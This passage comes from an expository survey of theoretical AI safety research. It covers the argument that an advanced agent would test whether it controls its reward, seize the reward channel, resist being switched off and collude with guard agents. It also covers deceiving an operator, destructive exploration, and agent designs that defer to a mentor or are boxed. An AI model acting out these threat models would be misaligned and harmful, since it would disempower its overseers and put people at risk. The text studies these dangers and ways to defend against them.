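Neither definition covers side effects. For example, every optimal policy might scratch the floor even though the agent has no incentive to control the floor's condition. Carey and colleagues added a category of "impact incentives" in a 2025 revision of their paper.

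Other researchers have applied the test to newer designs. In *MONA* (2025), the agent chooses each action for its immediate reward and an overseer's approval, and does not plan for later rewards. The diagram shows that it has no incentive to control later states or rewards, while an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them. The MONA agent still has an incentive to control the approval it gets for its current action, so an overseer it could deceive in one step would still be at risk.

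In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues count it as an advantage that one can study incentives without fully understanding how a system works internally. However, the analysis describes the best policy, which training may not produce. A trained system may never discover a way to tamper that would increase its reward, or it may tamper when doing so is not the best policy. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) studies wireheading in such a setting, where an agent can give itself a capped internal reward that does nothing for the task, although abandoning the task is not optimal.

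The analysis also depends on the designers having drawn every arrow that matters. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the causal relationships must be known and that relationships that change over time are hard to express in a diagram. They think knowing the relationships is less of a problem when analyzing incentives than elsewhere, because many of the arrows follow from how the designers build the agent and its objective. For example, the arrow from the present reward function to a later reward is a line in a program. But the assumption that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions does not follow from the design, because the function runs on a physical computer that people and other programs may be able to read.

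## The argument that advanced agents will take control of their reward

An influence diagram can show that an agent would gain by tampering with its reward, but not whether the agent would discover that it could. Ring and Orseau did not address that question either, because they assumed that their agents had explored enough to be confident that the delusion box existed. Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne tried to answer it in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). They argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would suspect that it could control its reward, test the suspicion, and then protect that control from people. In an essay on the news site The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter concluded that deploying such an agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

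The argument rests on six assumptions and is not a theorem. Several of the assumptions are only claims that something is likely, and nobody has derived them from the definition of a particular agent. Cohen, then a doctoral student at Oxford, goes through all six in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He says that the uncertainty about the future lies in the assumptions, so anyone who doubts the conclusion can ask which of them is false.

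### A box, a camera and two hypotheses

In the argument's main example, the designers have a perfect measure of what they want. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. The designers want an agent to raise this number. They point a camera at the box, and a computer reads the digits in the image and passes the result to the agent as its reward.

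As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, two hypotheses explain the agent's past rewards equally well. One is that the reward equals the number on the box, and the other is that it equals the number the camera records. Cohen calls the first the distal model and the second the proximal model, because the camera is closer to the agent's own computation. More data gathered under these conditions can't show which is correct, just as more data couldn't distinguish the mirror-image worlds in the work on corrupted rewards.

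Here, however, the agent can test the two hypotheses by holding a sheet of paper marked "1" between the box and the camera. If the reward stays at the 0.6 shown on the box, the box hypothesis is right. If it jumps to 1, the camera hypothesis is right. The system's design guarantees that the reward will jump to 1.

Cohen dislikes the term "specification gaming" for this problem because it suggests that choosing the reward more carefully would solve it. CoastRunners had a bad scoring rule, but the problem remains even with the magic box's perfect one, because the box's number still has to reach the agent through a physical device.

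### The six assumptions

The first four assumptions lead to the experiment, and the last two lead from its result to a conflict with people.

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do, including hypotheses about where its reward comes from. Cohen's example is an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each, and has to work out early in each game what earns reward. If this assumption is false, the agent may never think of the camera hypothesis.
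2. The agent plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information. If it doesn't, it may consider both hypotheses and never test them.
3. The agent does not start out regarding the box hypothesis as far more plausible than the camera hypothesis. If it does, it has no reason to spend time on a test. Cohen expects this of a chess program, since "winning brings reward" is much simpler than a hypothesis about a computer on Earth that simulates a chess game. An agent that already needs a detailed model of cameras and computers for its work can represent the camera hypothesis at little extra cost.
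4. Testing is cheap. If it is expensive, a rational agent may leave the question open. A chess program that can only move pieces would struggle to design any test at all.
5. The agent's possible actions include some way to gain enough power to control its reward, and the agent can find it. Otherwise the agent learns that the camera hypothesis is true but can't exploit it for long.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat less capable opponents in any contest that it is possible to win. If this is false, people may stop the agent.

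### From a cheap test to a takeover

A simple calculation shows why an agent with a long future would run the test. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per step, and a test costs the whole reward for one step. If the camera hypothesis is true, the agent can earn 1 at every later step. Let p be the probability it gives to that hypothesis, and n the number of steps left after the test. The agent expects to gain 0.4pn and lose 0.6, so the test is worthwhile when

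$$p>\frac{1.5}{n}.$$

With five steps left, the camera hypothesis is worth testing only if p is above 30%. With a million steps left, 1.5 in a million is enough, so the hypothesis can be worth testing even if it is quite implausible.

However, a simplicity prior can easily produce probabilities this low. If the camera hypothesis needed a program 20 bits longer than the box hypothesis did (less than three typed characters), Solomonoff's prior would give it about a millionth of the weight, and an agent with a million steps left would not test it. Nobody knows which hypothesis has the shorter program, or by how much, so the third assumption is hard to judge even for an agent as precisely defined as AIXI.

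Designers might try to make the camera hypothesis less plausible by holding false numbers in front of the camera during training and pressing a button to mark those rewards as invalid. The agent could then switch to the only slightly more complicated hypothesis that its reward is whatever the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button. Cohen said on Hear This Idea that enough complications of this kind might make an agent ignore the hypothesis, and that he would like people to investigate this.

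Once the test has ruled out the box hypothesis, the agent will maximize the number the camera sees. It could tape a "1" over the lens, but people would notice that it had stopped improving the world and would switch it off. An agent that cares about the distant future would then lose almost all its potential reward. Overwriting the memory cell that stores the reward has the same drawback. Cohen therefore expects tampering to increase the agent's total reward only if the agent can also keep people from interfering.

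The agent also never stops seeking more security. If it can raise the probability of maximum reward over the next million years from 0.999999 to 0.9999999, it will do so, because its goal doesn't penalize using the energy this takes. Cohen imagines the agent building defences against comets. People need some of the same energy to grow food, so they would compete for it with a more capable opponent.

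This reasoning depends on how confident the agent is that a takeover would succeed. Suppose honest work would earn an average reward of r̄ per step forever, a successful takeover would earn 1 per step, and a failed one would earn 0. The agent should attempt a takeover only if it thinks the chance of success is greater than r̄. An agent that already averages 0.95 would therefore need to be more than 95% confident. But if the agent expects people to replace it eventually, honest work is worth less and the threshold falls.

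Cohen thinks that using other advanced agents as guards would not help, because they would also take control of their own rewards if they could. A stronger agent could offer to secure maximum reward for the guards as well as itself, and they would have no reason to refuse. He thinks that two equally capable agents would cooperate too, since a single defence against comets would protect both. This requires an assumption beyond the six, that each agent trusts the other to keep its side of the bargain.

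### Does reward become the goal?

All of this assumes that the agent chooses its actions to get reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argues that reinforcement learning need not produce such an agent. In the training methods he considers, reward is a number that an algorithm uses to adjust a neural network. The adjustment strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action.

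Suppose a robot gets a reward each time it waters a dry plant. Training strengthens the computations that recognize dry soil and fetch water. The network need not represent the reward, and training can't strengthen tampering that the robot has never tried. If the robot later becomes intelligent enough to see that it could fake its reward, it will judge that option by the goals it already has, and faking the reward leaves the plants dry. It may also foresee that faked rewards would retrain it to care about something else. It would then avoid them for the same reason that the realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues keeps its utility function.

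This objection is compatible with the first two assumptions. An agent can form excellent hypotheses about the source of its reward, and plan rationally, without caring about reward.

Cohen replies that an agent in unfamiliar situations has to learn its goal. In a new video game, it must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about what it should do. A physical device delivers that observation, so the agent can interfere with the device, whether or not anyone calls the observation a reward. A chat assistant might work only to hear "perfect, that's great", and could then tamper with the microphone. Cohen also doubts that an agent could get far more reward than any person without trying to.

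Human evolution seems to support Turner, since natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet few people make that their goal. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and can test a behaviour only in real lives, so it could not prepare people for recent inventions such as sperm banks. A training algorithm with a model of the world can test a policy in imagined situations and correct goals that have only coincided with reward so far.

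His answer about video games is less convincing, because treating an observation as evidence about a goal is different from maximizing that observation. Everitt and Hutter's constrained value learner treats reward as evidence and gains nothing by faking it. But they had to add the constraint, and without it their agent jammed its own sensor.

The two sides are also partly discussing different agents. In 2023 Turner added a note that his essay covers model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network directly from reward without learning a separate model of the world. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne discuss agents that plan using hypotheses about reward, as AIXI does by definition. According to the forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern had argued to Turner that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do aim at reward. The post includes a request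 for proofs or experiments showing when this happens.

Cohen and Turner still disagree about the result of policy-gradient training on a wide enough range of tasks. Cohen expects the most successful networks to test hypotheses about reward somewhere in their internal computation, while Turner does not expect even very capable networks to make reward their main goal.

An experiment based on Turner's definition of a reward optimizer could decide between his view and Cohen's. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. For example, it would rather get the reward for eating pizza without eating any than eat the pizza without the reward. In the magic box example, experimenters could let a capable, broadly trained agent either hold a "1" in front of the camera and leave the world as it is, or improve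 the world while a sheet marked "0" covers the lens. If such agents reliably chose the first option, the result would support Cohen's view, and if they reliably chose the second, it would support Turner's.

An agent seizing the device that delivers its reward would not settle the matter, because, as Quintin Pope remarks in a quotation in Turner's essay, an AI would probably want control of its reward button anyway, to prevent unwanted changes to its values. Most observed reward hacking would not settle it either, because an agent can exploit a loophole in a scoring rule without tampering with the reward channel. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) draws this distinction and describes demonstrations of wireheading as limited.

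Choosing the false "1" would be stronger evidence than refusing it, because a reward optimizer that recognized the experiment as a test might improve the world to avoid being switched off.

### Designs that might escape the argument

Cohen recommends that researchers look for agents that violate at least one of the assumptions. An agent that maximizes reward over only the next few time steps violates the fourth assumption, because a test would take up much of that time. It would also have little time to gain power. But an agent that maximizes reward until a clock runs out might break the clock. If the clock runs for an hour, designers should ask whether the agent could break it within the hour, not whether it could take over the world in that time. Confining such an agent together with its human operator can make the fifth assumption false.

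The second assumption can fail by design too. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that judges each plan by the worst prediction among its more probable world-models. Suppose one of these models predicts a reward of 1 for tampering, and another predicts 0.1 because tampering would displease the operators. An ordinary Bayesian agent may find it worthwhile to test which is right. The pessimistic agent values tampering at no more than 0.1, so it continues with honest work that earns 0.6.

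Imitation avoids the problem in a different way. No person has ever taken over the world, so an accurate imitator of people would not do so either. Cohen would prefer that developers use only imitation and not try his other proposals.

Having the agent infer its goal from human behaviour does less to avoid the problem. The agent learns about people's actions from a recording, and it could hypothesize either that people acted to achieve things in the world or that they acted to make human-like actions appear in the recording. An agent that adopted the second hypothesis would take over the recording machine. Cohen thinks an agent might find this hypothesis less plausible than the camera hypothesis, which would make the third assumption more likely to fail.

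### A proposal to ban some agents

If the argument is right, an agent too weak to defeat people has a reason to behave well, because they would switch it off if they saw it misbehave. Its good behaviour would then be weak evidence of how a stronger version would behave. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell, *Science*, 2024) draws a policy conclusion from this difficulty. It argues that the incentive to deceive people and escape their control applies to long-term planning agents in general, not just to those trained by reinforcement learning. It also argues that tests of sufficiently capable agents are likely to miss the danger.

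They therefore propose that governments ban developers from building such agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. The paper's published abstract also mentions mandatory reporting. The proposal does not depend entirely on the outcome of the dispute with Turner, since a long-term planner with some other goal could also have reason to resist being switched off. Regulators would have to decide which agents are "sufficiently capable" without relying on how safely those agents behave in tests.

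*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) cites the proposed ban but favours regulating agents by how autonomously they operate. It raises the same concern about testing, giving the example of an agent that behaves harmlessly until a fixed date after its release. A rule based on autonomy could apply to an agent whose capabilities regulators can't measure reliably. But limits on autonomy protect people only if the agent cannot deceive or manipulate its supervisors.

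## Why learning to be optimal everywhere requires dangerous exploration

The agent that Cohen, Hutter and Osborne describe tests whether it can control its reward because it expects the test to increase that reward. If designers want a guarantee that an agent will eventually find the best policy in any environment, the agent may also have to try things that it expects to be bad. AIXI has no such guarantee. Hutter conjectured in 2004 that AIXI would come to act optimally on average in every computable environment, but Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. Lattimore and Hutter recount this history in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011). Researchers in Hutter's group then designed agents that explore enough to have the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues later proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that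 this much exploration is dangerous.

### Two definitions of eventual success

Lattimore and Hutter measure success by the gap between the best value attainable from the present history and the value of the agent's own policy. A policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment μ of a class, the gap shrinks to zero with probability 1:

$$V^*_\mu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})\;\to\;0 .$$

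It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap shrinks to zero:

$$\frac1t\sum_{k=1}^{t}\left[V^*_\mu(h_{<k})-V^\pi_\mu(h_{<k})\right]\;\to\;0 .$$

A weakly optimal agent can go on making serious mistakes forever, provided they take up a vanishing fraction of its time.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers. One lever pays 1 with probability 2/3 and the other with probability 1/3. Suppose an agent pulls the worse lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the better one at all other steps. It makes 20 bad pulls in the first million steps, so it meets the weak definition on this machine. It fails the strong one because its value drops by the same amount each time it is about to make another bad pull. An agent that pulls the worse lever at step t with probability 1/t meets both definitions here. It makes about 14 bad pulls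 in the first million steps and never stops making them completely, but its chance of a bad pull approaches zero.

Both definitions compare the agent with the best it could do from its current situation, so an agent stuck in a trap still counts as optimal. Lattimore and Hutter pointed out this weakness when they introduced the definitions and thought it unavoidable for agents that learn in worlds with traps.

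### Why a fixed schedule of random exploration fails

An agent may have to accept a long run of low rewards to find a good policy. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, the action "up" gives a reward of ½ and "down" gives 0, so a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of "down". A second environment is identical up to that point, but afterwards a long enough run of "down" leads to a reward of 1 at every later step. A deterministic agent that has stopped making such runs never discovers this, so no deterministic policy can be strongly optimal in all computable environments if its discount is computable. The proof does not rule out every policy that acts partly at random, because such a policy's chance of exploring can approach zero while it still explores infinitely often.

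The 1/t schedule has this property, but it is not enough in general. Suppose an environment rewards an unusual action only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The chances of exploring at those steps are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, which add up to 1. On average, the agent explores at only one of them, and it has a 29% chance of exploring at none. A schedule that falls more slowly fails in the same way when the opportunities are rarer.

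Random exploration can work if its rate never falls. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes an agent that predicts its own future rewards directly, without a model of the world, and takes random actions at a constant rate forever. Kim and Lee prove that the agent's gap from optimal performance eventually stays below any small margin the designer chooses, provided its hypotheses include the true distribution of its future rewards.

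### Three agents that explore according to their beliefs

The established methods link exploration to the agent's beliefs. We can compare them using the earlier example of the Bayesian agent that pulls a safe left lever forever. It assigns probability ¼ to model A, where the right lever gives more reward, and ¾ to model B, where pulling the right lever once ends all reward.

Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, draws one world-model at random from the posterior and acts as if it were true. In the version that Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) study in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, the agent follows the best policy for that model until most of the discount weight has passed, and then draws again. The agent with the two levers pulls the left lever and learns nothing each time it draws B, but pulls the right lever once it draws A. After ten draws,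 there is a 94% chance that it has pulled the right lever at least once.

The true model keeps a positive posterior weight, so the agent keeps drawing it and learns how well the best policy performs. It also tests any model that wrongly predicts a better result. Leike and colleagues proved that the expected gap between the agent's performance and the best possible performance shrinks to zero, a slightly different standard from strong and weak optimality. Cohen and colleagues class the agent as weakly optimal.

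BayesExp, which Lattimore and Hutter introduced in 2014 and Leike later revised, explores when it expects to learn enough. It measures learning by the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, from its later beliefs to its present ones:

$$\mathrm{IG}(h'\mid h)=\sum_{\nu}w(\nu\mid hh')\,\log\frac{w(\nu\mid hh')}{w(\nu\mid h)} .$$

Here h is the history so far, h′ is what happens next, and w is the posterior weight of a world-model. If the right lever gives reward, the weight of A rises from ¼ to 1, a gain of 2 bits. If it ends all reward, the weight of B rises from ¾ to 1, a gain of about 0.42 bits. The expected gain is about 0.81 bits. BayesExp explores whenever the expected gain exceeds a threshold that falls towards zero, so it will eventually pull the right lever. Leike proved that BayesExp is weakly optimal if its horizon grows more slowly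 than its age.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, introduced Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, and proved that it meets the strong definition. Inq considers "expeditions" of every length m, each planned to teach it as much as possible. It takes the next action of an expedition with probability

$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\;\eta\times\text{expected information gain}\right\},$$

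where η is a constant that the designer sets. The first term limits a one-step expedition to a probability of ½ and a ten-step one to 1/1100. With η set to 1, Inq pulls the right lever at its very first step with probability at least ½.

Inq decides afresh at each step whether to explore instead of committing to a whole expedition, because long commitments would make its value drop sharply again and again. Its prior contains a finite amount of uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and its exploration fades as the information it expects to gain approaches zero. By then it can predict the results of any course of action over a fixed horizon. The proof requires that the agent not become increasingly far-sighted as it ages. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent without this limit can be strongly optimal in all computable environments.

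An optimistic agent, which acts on the most favourable world-model that still fits the evidence, would also pull the right lever at once. Sunehag and Hutter proved in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) that this simpler approach succeeds in finite classes of environments and some infinite ones.

### Everything happens or becomes inaccessible

All these agents pull the right lever, and they must do so to be optimal in model A. Models A and B look identical until the agent pulls the lever, so an agent that is certain to pull it in A is also certain to pull it in B, where it loses everything.

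Cohen and colleagues extend this reasoning to all computable environments. They define an event as a set of infinite histories, such as all those in which a robot falls down a staircase. The event E is accessible infinitely often if four things exist: a computable plan, a recognizable situation that recurs infinitely often, a number of steps k, and a fixed probability ε above zero. Whenever the situation occurs, carrying out the plan for k steps must cause E with a probability greater than ε:

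$$P_\mu^{\text{plan}}\left(E\text{ happens within }k\text{ steps}\mid h_{<t}\right)>\varepsilon .$$

Otherwise E becomes inaccessible. After some time, the agent no longer gets recognizable opportunities to cause E with any fixed probability, however small.

The theorem also relies on the No Heaven assumption that no course of action in the true environment has a value approaching 1, the maximum. Under this assumption, if an agent is strongly optimal in all computable environments, then with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

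The proof first shows that the agent tries everything infinitely often. Suppose it has carried out some plan from a recurring situation nine times and will never do so again. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the true one until the tenth attempt, and then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent never makes that attempt, so it sees the same history and behaves the same way in both environments. In the second environment, it keeps passing up a value of 1 for one that stays below 1 by the No Heaven assumption. The gap between its value and the optimal value therefore does not shrink to zero there, which contradicts strong optimality. The proof extends this to plans longer than one step by induction on their length, applying the argument to the last step. Leike had already noted that an asymptotically optimal agent must explore every trap because it "might contain hidden treasure".

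Suppose the robot keeps returning to the top of the staircase, and each attempt to roll forward for three steps has just over a 1% chance of destroying it. Its chance of surviving 100 attempts is about 37%, and its chance of surviving 1,000 is about 0.004%. Since the number of attempts has no limit, the robot is certain to be destroyed if the staircase stays accessible.

A similar theorem holds for weakly optimal agents, but only for situations that take up a positive fraction of all time steps. Each event either happens or stops being accessible from any such situation. A weakly optimal robot could survive if it reached the staircase only at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on.

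When the event is the agent's own destruction, Cohen and colleagues conclude that the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning permanently unable to bring about its own destruction. They deliberately leave "destroyed" undefined because the theorem holds for any definition, such as never receiving reward again. The theorem also applies to harm to others, such as a fire in the building where the robot works.

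### How far the theorem reaches

The No Heaven assumption excludes not only paradise but also worlds with a delusion box that shows a reward of 1 forever, worlds where the agent can take lasting control of its reward, and worlds where people decide to give the agent nearly maximal rewards forever. An agent that recognized it was in such a world could stop exploring, but its policy would then in effect be frozen. The assumption allows maximal rewards infinitely often, as long as they do not fill most of the agent's horizon. According to Cohen and colleagues, Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq still try everything even in the excluded worlds, so the conclusion holds for these three agents without the assumption.

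The theorem does not specify when the agent might be destroyed, which could be at its first step or after a billion years. It also does not apply directly to any program that people could run. For any deterministic program, one can write an environment that rewards whatever action the program does not choose, so no such program is even weakly optimal in all computable environments. Cohen and colleagues note that a small change to this argument rules out strong optimality for programs that use random numbers. However, the conflict already arises with two levers and two models, so it does not depend on such a large class of environments.

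Inaccessibility may be harmless. If engineers put a gate across the staircase, falling down it becomes inaccessible, and the robot has lost nothing useful. Losing every means of reaching destruction is a much larger change, which Cohen and colleagues compare to being in a mental hospital where patients cannot even have pens. An agent in the real world can nearly always find some way to destroy itself, so losing every such way would usually mean losing most of its abilities. An inaccessible event can also still happen. If the danger of successive attempts falls from ¼ to 1/9 to 1/16 and so on, it eventually drops below any fixed ε, yet an agent that makes every attempt still has an even chance of being destroyed.

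The most direct response is to give up asymptotic optimality as a goal. One of the paper's three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, although this meant he might miss a great opportunity for the rest of his life. AIXI can make the same choice. In one example, a safe action always gives a reward of ½. A risky action gives 0 before some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% prior probability that it always gives 0. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, trying the risky action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. If the agent tries it again at step 100 and gets 0, it becomes 99% sure that the action will never give a reward. The expected value of another attempt is then at most 0.46, which is less than the 0.5 from the safe action, so the agent stops trying. If the risky action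 starts to give a reward at step 1,000, the agent will miss half the attainable reward from then on.

Cohen and colleagues call such behaviour reasonable, and the example of the two levers supports this view. But designers who give up asymptotic optimality need another standard. Leike considers asymptotic optimality the only nontrivial objective standard for general reinforcement learning, although he warns that it gives agents no incentive to avoid traps. An agent that acts optimally by its own beliefs is safe only if its prior is not harmful. Cohen and colleagues propose a weaker guarantee for an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor.

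### Safety results that assume recovery

Researchers already knew that agents designed for low regret, which counts every loss from the start, fall into traps. Leike and colleagues had to assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes to prove that the average regret of Thompson sampling falls to zero. Asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement because it ignores all past losses, but it still leads to destruction or incapacity.

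This weakens several safety results on corrupted rewards and interruption. The quantilizing agent of Everitt and colleagues first has to visit every state, and Orseau and Armstrong's interruptible agents have to keep exploring. The proofs rely on this exploration, which in a world with traps can destroy the agent before the proven behaviour appears. They therefore support safety only in environments where every mistake can be undone.

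Designers can sometimes make the assumption nearly true. Cohen and colleagues compare this to parents arranging a child's surroundings so that the child may break an arm but not a neck. By adulthood, the child should know enough to judge which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate. An asymptotically optimal agent could not learn this caution, because it would still have to try everything after leaving the protected environment.

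## Agents that defer to a mentor

An agent that has to become optimal in every environment must try everything, including actions that destroy it. Cohen, Hutter and their co-authors designed three agents that leave exploration to a mentor. The mentor is a human or a known-safe policy that chooses the action when the agent defers. Each agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor while deferring less and less. The agents differ in what restrains them when they act on their own.

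### Mentee

Cohen and colleagues introduced Mentee in the same paper as their theorem on destructive exploration. Like AIXI, Mentee normally follows the policy with the highest expected reward under its Bayes mixture. Its mentor need not be an expert, but designers must be able to trust the mentor not to explore recklessly, so for a flying task they would want a pilot.

Mentee has beliefs about the environment and about the mentor's policy, and it defers when it expects the mentor's actions to teach it about either. Let G be the information that Mentee expected, k steps ago, to gain from m steps under the mentor. The probability that it defers now is

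$$p(h_{<t})=\sum_{m\ge 1}\frac{1}{m(m+1)}\left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k<m}\min\left(\frac{\eta\,G_{m,k}}{m},\,1\right)\right],$$

where η is a constant that the designer sets. (In the first few steps, k cannot reach back past the start of the agent's life.) The outer sum covers lessons of every length, and longer ones count for less. A lesson that looked valuable a few steps ago still counts until its m steps are over, which gives the mentor a chance to finish it.

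Cohen and colleagues proved two limit results for agents that don't become increasingly far-sighted with age. With probability 1,

$$p(h_{<t})\to 0\qquad\text{and}\qquad \liminf_{t\to\infty}\left[V^{\text{Mentee}}_\mu(h_{<t})-V^{\text{mentor}}_\mu(h_{<t})\right]\ge 0 .$$

Like Inq's exploration, Mentee's deferral fades because there is only a finite amount to learn. Once the mentor has little left to teach, Mentee can accurately predict the reward it would get by following the mentor's policy. If that reward were higher than its own policy's, Mentee would switch to the mentor's policy. An agent could match its mentor by always deferring, so the important achievement is matching the mentor with less and less help.

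They also tested a simplified Mentee in a maze of 100 squares. Dispensers at least five moves from the start gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Each square had a 20% chance of being a trap, which gave a reward of −30 at every step after the agent entered it. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred on about 6.7% of steps. It could have earned more by returning to a dispenser sooner after the mentor had led it away.

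The mentor's perfect knowledge of the traps gave Mentee a large advantage, and few real mentors would have such knowledge. Mentee also has no protection against a fatal mistake while pursuing reward. In the two-lever example, suppose Mentee gives a probability of ¾, instead of ¼, to the model in which the right lever gives 0.9 each time. It then expects 0.675 per step from that lever, more than the 0.5 from the left one, and may pull it even if the mentor never has. If pulling it ends all reward, Mentee still satisfies the theorem, because the theorem compares it with a mentor who takes over after the mistake.

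Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee is safe only in how it explores. A mentor who could recognize dangerous actions might do better to veto them and otherwise leave the agent alone. But people may avoid some dangerous sequences of actions only because the sequences are too complicated to think of, and they might not recognize the danger if an agent began one.

### An agent in a sealed room

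In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) instead sought to make power over the outside world useless to the agent. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1.

The agent acts in episodes and maximizes only the reward of the current one. To leave, an operator has to press a button that ends the episode and then opens the door. The agent gets a reward of 0 for any remaining steps. The next episode begins when an operator returns and the door locks again.

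If the agent persuaded the operator to go out and put it in charge of a bank, the agent would already have received all its rewards for the episode by the time the operator reached the street. Control of the bank could affect only later episodes, which the agent doesn't consider when choosing its current actions. In an influence diagram, no path leads from the agent's actions through the outside world to the rewards it is trying to maximize.

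However, the agent has to learn this, and it faces the same ambiguity as the agent with the magic box and the camera. Its reward might be the number that the operator types or the number that the computer stores. If it is the stored number, the agent could gain by tricking the operator into starting something outside that later alters the computer's memory. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a reassuring influence diagram is not enough to show that an agent will behave well.

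The agent's prior favors world-models that need less memory during an episode. Each world-model is a program with limited working memory during an episode and unlimited memory between episodes. Every extra unit of memory that a model needs during the episode multiplies its prior weight by a fixed number below 1. If that number is ½, a model that needs 20 more units than another starts with about a millionth of its weight. A model can wait until the episode ends to compute what happened in the outside world, unless its predicted rewards depend on outside events that the agent set in motion. In that case, it has to compute those events during the episode, which should take more memory and so lower its prior weight.

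The word "should" here conceals the assumption on which the proof rests. Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if the rewards it predicts do not depend on outside events caused by the agent's actions in the same episode. They assume that every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory during an episode than the true model does. The proof then has three steps:

1. The agent plans with its single most probable model, which eventually becomes as accurate as required for the course of action the agent is following.
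2. If the memory penalty is severe enough, this model will probably end up using no more memory than the true one.
3. By the assumption, an accurate model that uses so little memory must be benign.

As the penalty becomes more severe, the probability that the agent eventually plans only with benign models approaches 1.

The evidence for the assumption is thin. Cohen and colleagues found that programs scoring above the median on a public leaderboard of reinforcement learning tasks used more memory in larger environments. They present this as a proof of concept. But the assumption covers every accurate model, so a general trend cannot establish it, and one compact exception could defeat the proof. The theorem also gives no time by which the agent will become safe. A more severe penalty could delay safety, because it also favours models that are too small to be accurate.

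The mentor, who is not the operator, takes over for whole episodes at a time. The probability p of this is η times the information that the agent expects to gain, up to a maximum of 1. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, give a proof that leads to the bound

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}p_i^2\right]\le\frac{\eta\,H}{w(\mu)\,w(\pi^h)} .$$

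Here H is the entropy of the prior, which measures the agent's initial uncertainty, and the w's are its prior weights for the true world and the mentor's true policy. If η is 1, H is 20 bits and both weights are 0.01, the sum is at most 200,000. On average, the probability of deferring can then be 10% or higher in at most 20 million episodes, a bound too large to guarantee that the mentor's work will end soon.

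Even with a benign model, the agent has a reason to convince the operator rather than to be right. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the operator could ask in the next episode for the best argument against the agent's last proposal. They regard such deception as a problem people can fix by trial and error, because the agent isn't trying to gain power outside the room. But even without that incentive, a persuasive but mistaken plan could do serious damage once the operator takes it out of the room.

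### Pessimism about the most probable worlds

The pessimistic agent needs neither a sealed room nor short episodes. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter restrain it by changing how it evaluates its plans. The agent ranks its world-models by posterior weight and takes them from the top until their weights add up to more than β, a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. Calling this set 𝓜ᵝ, the agent follows the policy with the best worst-case value in the set:

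$$\pi^\beta=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal M^\beta_t}V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) .$$

Suppose a delivery robot can go by road or take a shortcut over a bridge, and considers three world-models:

| World-model | Robot's belief | Value of the road | Value of the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge is sound | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| The bridge is icy and slow | 0.37 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| The bridge collapses | 0.03 | 0.6 | 0 |

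An ordinary Bayesian agent expects a value of about 0.8 from the bridge and crosses it. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.95 also crosses. Its two most probable models cover 97% of its belief, so it ignores the third, in which the bridge collapses, and the worst remaining value is 0.7. With β = 0.98, the agent must include the third model, which lowers the bridge's worst value to 0, so it takes the road.

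Left to itself, this agent might never find out whether the bridge is sound. It therefore has a rule for asking the mentor to act. At each step, it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor's policy at random according to its beliefs, and calculates three numbers:

- X is the value of the drawn mentor policy in the drawn world.
- Y is the worst-case value of the agent's own best policy.
- Z is a random positive number, for example one drawn evenly from the range between 0 and 2.

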